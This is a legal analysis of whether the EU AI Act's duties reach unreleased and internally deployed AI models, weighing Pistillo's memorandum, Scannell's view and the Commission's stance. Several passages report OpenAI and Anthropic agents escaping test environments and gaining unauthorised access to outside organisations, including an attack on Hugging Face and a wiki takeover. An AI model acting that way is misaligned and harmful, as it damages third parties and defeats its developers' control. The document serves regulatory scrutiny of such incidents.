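AI companies often use their strongest models for months before customers can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The Act's treatment of such models became a practical question in summer 2026, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests. Whether the Act covers unreleased models depends on Article 2 and on separate wording for general-purpose models.

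### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to whoever places the models on the market. The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a model still in development is not legally a general-purpose model, however capable it is.

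Recital 97 describes the exception more narrowly, as covering models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that its developer also uses to draft contracts may therefore fall outside the exception, even if no customer has had access to it.

Under the recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. But the duties should "in any case" not apply if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

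Recital 109, which exempts scientific researchers from the duties of model providers, refers to people who "develop or use" models. An AI company might cite the word "or" to claim this exemption when its scientists use a model that it built for other purposes. Pistillo rejects this reading because Article 2(6) requires that a model be both developed and put into service for scientific research, and the article takes precedence over a recital.

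### Duties that begin before release

Some duties for models with systemic risk seem to start well before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will reach it. A company can usually calculate from its training plans whether a model will reach the threshold, so the deadline may pass before training ends.

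Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large amount of data. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to assessing systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, including before release. They also agree to continue development only if they find those risks acceptable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Code also requires them to reassess their safety framework when near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Act itself does not mention near misses.

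All this is hard to reconcile with the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8). The Commission acknowledges the exclusion in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, but explains that many duties relate to developing models intended for the market. That reasoning fits a model awaiting release, but not obviously one that a company plans to keep in-house permanently.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as applying only once a company releases a model, but then covering its earlier work too. A company that had skipped risk assessment during training would be in breach on the day of release. This reading works well for documentation but poorly for notification, which under the Act is plainly meant to happen before release.

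Another way is to treat the specific duties as exceptions to the general exclusion, since EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. But Article 2(8) has an express exception for real-world testing and none for systemic risk.

### The case for leaving tests outside the Act

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity."

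The text strongly supports this position. Article 2(8) has no exception for dangerous tests, and the two events that end the exclusion, placing on the market and putting into service, are both acts of supply. A company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to describe such an escape as putting the agent into service. A company facing a large fine could also argue that penalties need a clear legal basis.

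Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. The definitions of "general-purpose AI model", "provider" and "placing on the market" all assume a release, so together they leave a gap for models being tested. The analysis treats this gap as a defect in a law written with finished models in mind.

Scannell likewise said that the legislators never imagined agents escaping during tests. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

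The exclusion is weaker if the model under test is a further-trained version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a pre-trained model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the Commission could argue that the release has already happened. A model from a new pre-training run would not raise this problem.

### The case for enforcement after an escape

The Commission accepts part of Scannell's argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the attack on the model repository Hugging Face, which also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident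 to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The best argument for this position is the purpose of the exclusion. The legislators wanted to protect research, but they kept real-world testing within the Act because it can affect outsiders. An escape affects outsiders too, without their consent. It is also odd to describe an attack on another company's servers as the developer's testing activity when the developer never planned it.

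It is hard to find a provision that makes the Act apply at that moment. Article 2(1) refers to placing on the market, putting into service, deployers in the EU and output used in the EU, but not to effects on the market. The definition of systemic risk includes a "significant impact on the Union market", but it identifies the dangers providers have to assess, not when their duties begin. The Commission could call an agent's commands "output", but "used in the Union" suggests that someone in the EU intended to use it.

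The Commission would have a stronger case if it treated the escape as evidence of an earlier breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the failure to assess and reduce the risks of development, as Article 55 requires.

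This theory requires the duty to exist during testing, which Scannell denies. The official's statement is compatible with this theory only if the Commission believes the duty applies throughout but chooses to act only when outsiders are harmed. A court would still have to decide whether the duty applied.

### The case for covering internal deployment

Pistillo argues that the Act can apply to an AI system that has neither escaped nor been released, because a company's own use of the system is enough. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

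Pistillo first argues that using an AI system internally can end its pre-market exclusion. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and the Act does not generally exclude internal use. A company that gives staff in its Paris office a new coding agent has therefore put that agent into service, so the exclusion no longer applies.

The Act may cover a general-purpose model even if it never leaves the company. The Act applies to these models only when a provider places them on the market, but under recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider puts an AI system containing it into service. Staff rarely use a model on its own. To write and run code, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, and adding these makes it part of an AI system.

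Pistillo also finds it odd that, under the opposite view, the Act would cover an in-house system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not one built on the company's most capable model, which may pose greater risks.

The memorandum also argues more broadly that "placing on the market" could include use within a business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But Pistillo admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

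A weakness of the main argument is that its crucial step depends on a recital. Pistillo relies on recital 97 to treat an internal model as released, but denies that recital 109 can widen the research exclusion. These positions are consistent only if recital 97 interprets the phrase "placing on the market" rather than adding a new meaning to it. An AI company would say that recital 97 adds a new meaning, and could also point out that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, while the AI Act contains nothing as explicit.

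### How far "in the Union" and internal processes limit the argument

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States. If only a company's US employees use a system, the company is not using it in the Union, and the first step of Pistillo's argument fails. Pistillo's example is a company that gives access to staff in its EU offices. The memorandum accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

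Pistillo suggests that the Act could apply through Article 2(1)(c), on output used in the EU, when colleagues in Paris use research produced by a system in California. But Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems, and under recital 97 a model counts as released only when the company makes the system available on the market or puts it into service. Sharing output may therefore bring the system under the Act but not the model, and the duties on systemic risk apply to the model.

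Recital 97's exception for internal processes is another obstacle, and the memorandum quotes it only in a footnote. A model that summarises staff meetings probably qualifies, as long as it does not affect anyone's rights. It is less clear whether a model that writes much of the code for the company's next product would qualify. The company could argue that the model was not essential because human engineers might have done the same work. The Commission could answer that the company now depends on the model to deliver the product.

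But the exception also supports Pistillo's argument, because there would be little reason to exempt some internal uses if the Act covered none of them. The argument is therefore most convincing when limited to systems that staff use in the EU for work that matters to customers or affects people's rights, rather than applied to all internal deployment.

### Is AI research science or product development?

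An AI company might reply that its in-house model serves only research, so Article 2(6) excludes it. Pistillo agrees that this exclusion can cover internal models but thinks it is narrow, because recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for the dividing line in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which defines the two separately.

REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product and process research as scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further, which may take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions: the scale of the work and its purpose.

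Applied to AI, these tests favour small experiments that do not aim to improve a product. Examples include training a "model organism", a model deliberately made to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault, and building a model for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. Pistillo counts research into using computer chips more efficiently as product research, and does the same for training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems. A model that a company builds to help design its next commercial model would probably fail the purpose test.

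The comparison has limits. A tonne of a chemical has no clear equivalent in AI, and some pure science is done on an enormous scale. Pistillo acknowledges this, giving the Large Hadron Collider as an example. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission may decide to include research on that scale. The GDPR sets no limit on scale and counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research.

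Purpose is not a reliable test either, because a method that researchers discover out of curiosity may end up in the next product. REACH also defines product research as a kind of "scientific development", so its definitions do not show that scientific research and product research are opposites. The comparison with REACH is more useful for finding clear examples of each than for deciding cases in between.

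### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so a careless answer is risky even for a company that believes its tests fall outside the Act.

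Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed the first information requests on 29 August. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said on 9 October that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

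According to Stanciuc, the requests about the summer's incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so these may have been a second round. OpenAI's case concerns the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The answer would be decisive under the unnamed official's reading but largely irrelevant under Scannell's.

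As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

The timing may give OpenAI another defence. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties for general-purpose models already applied but the Commission could not yet fine their providers. That power began on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish a breach that ended before then. The Commission could still look at whether poor risk assessment continued after that date.

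OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI later filed a serious incident report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, though Hennis doubts the takeover was serious enough to require one. OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

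These filings do not show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's view of the law. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### A worked example: one model, three readings

Suppose a company in California trains a new model using 3 × 10^25 operations and tests it for safety. It then gives staff in San Francisco and Paris a coding agent built on the model to help them develop the company's products. During a later test, the agent escapes and damages a German firm's servers. Finally, the company sells access to the model in the EU.

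| Stage | Tests are outside the Act (Scannell) | An escape allows enforcement (Commission official) | Internal deployment counts (Pistillo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Excluded, though this is hard to square with the duty to notify | The guidelines start the lifecycle here, and the company must notify the Commission | Training alone does not bring the model under the Act |
| Safety testing | Excluded | No enforcement | Excluded, because nobody is using the model for work yet |
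| Staff use | Not directly addressed; excluded if it counts as development | Not directly addressed; the guidelines treat some internal use as placing on the market | Covered because of the staff in Paris, unless the sole purpose is science |
| Escape | Still excluded, because the company supplied the agent to nobody | Enforceable, because the escape affected the EU | Already covered because of the staff use; the escape itself changes nothing |
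| EU release | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If the company had blocked access from Paris, Pistillo's main argument would not cover the model before release. The German firm would suffer the same damage, but the Commission would need another basis for applying the Act, such as the official's theory about escapes. A rule based on where employees work therefore lets companies easily avoid the Act without making their tests any safer.
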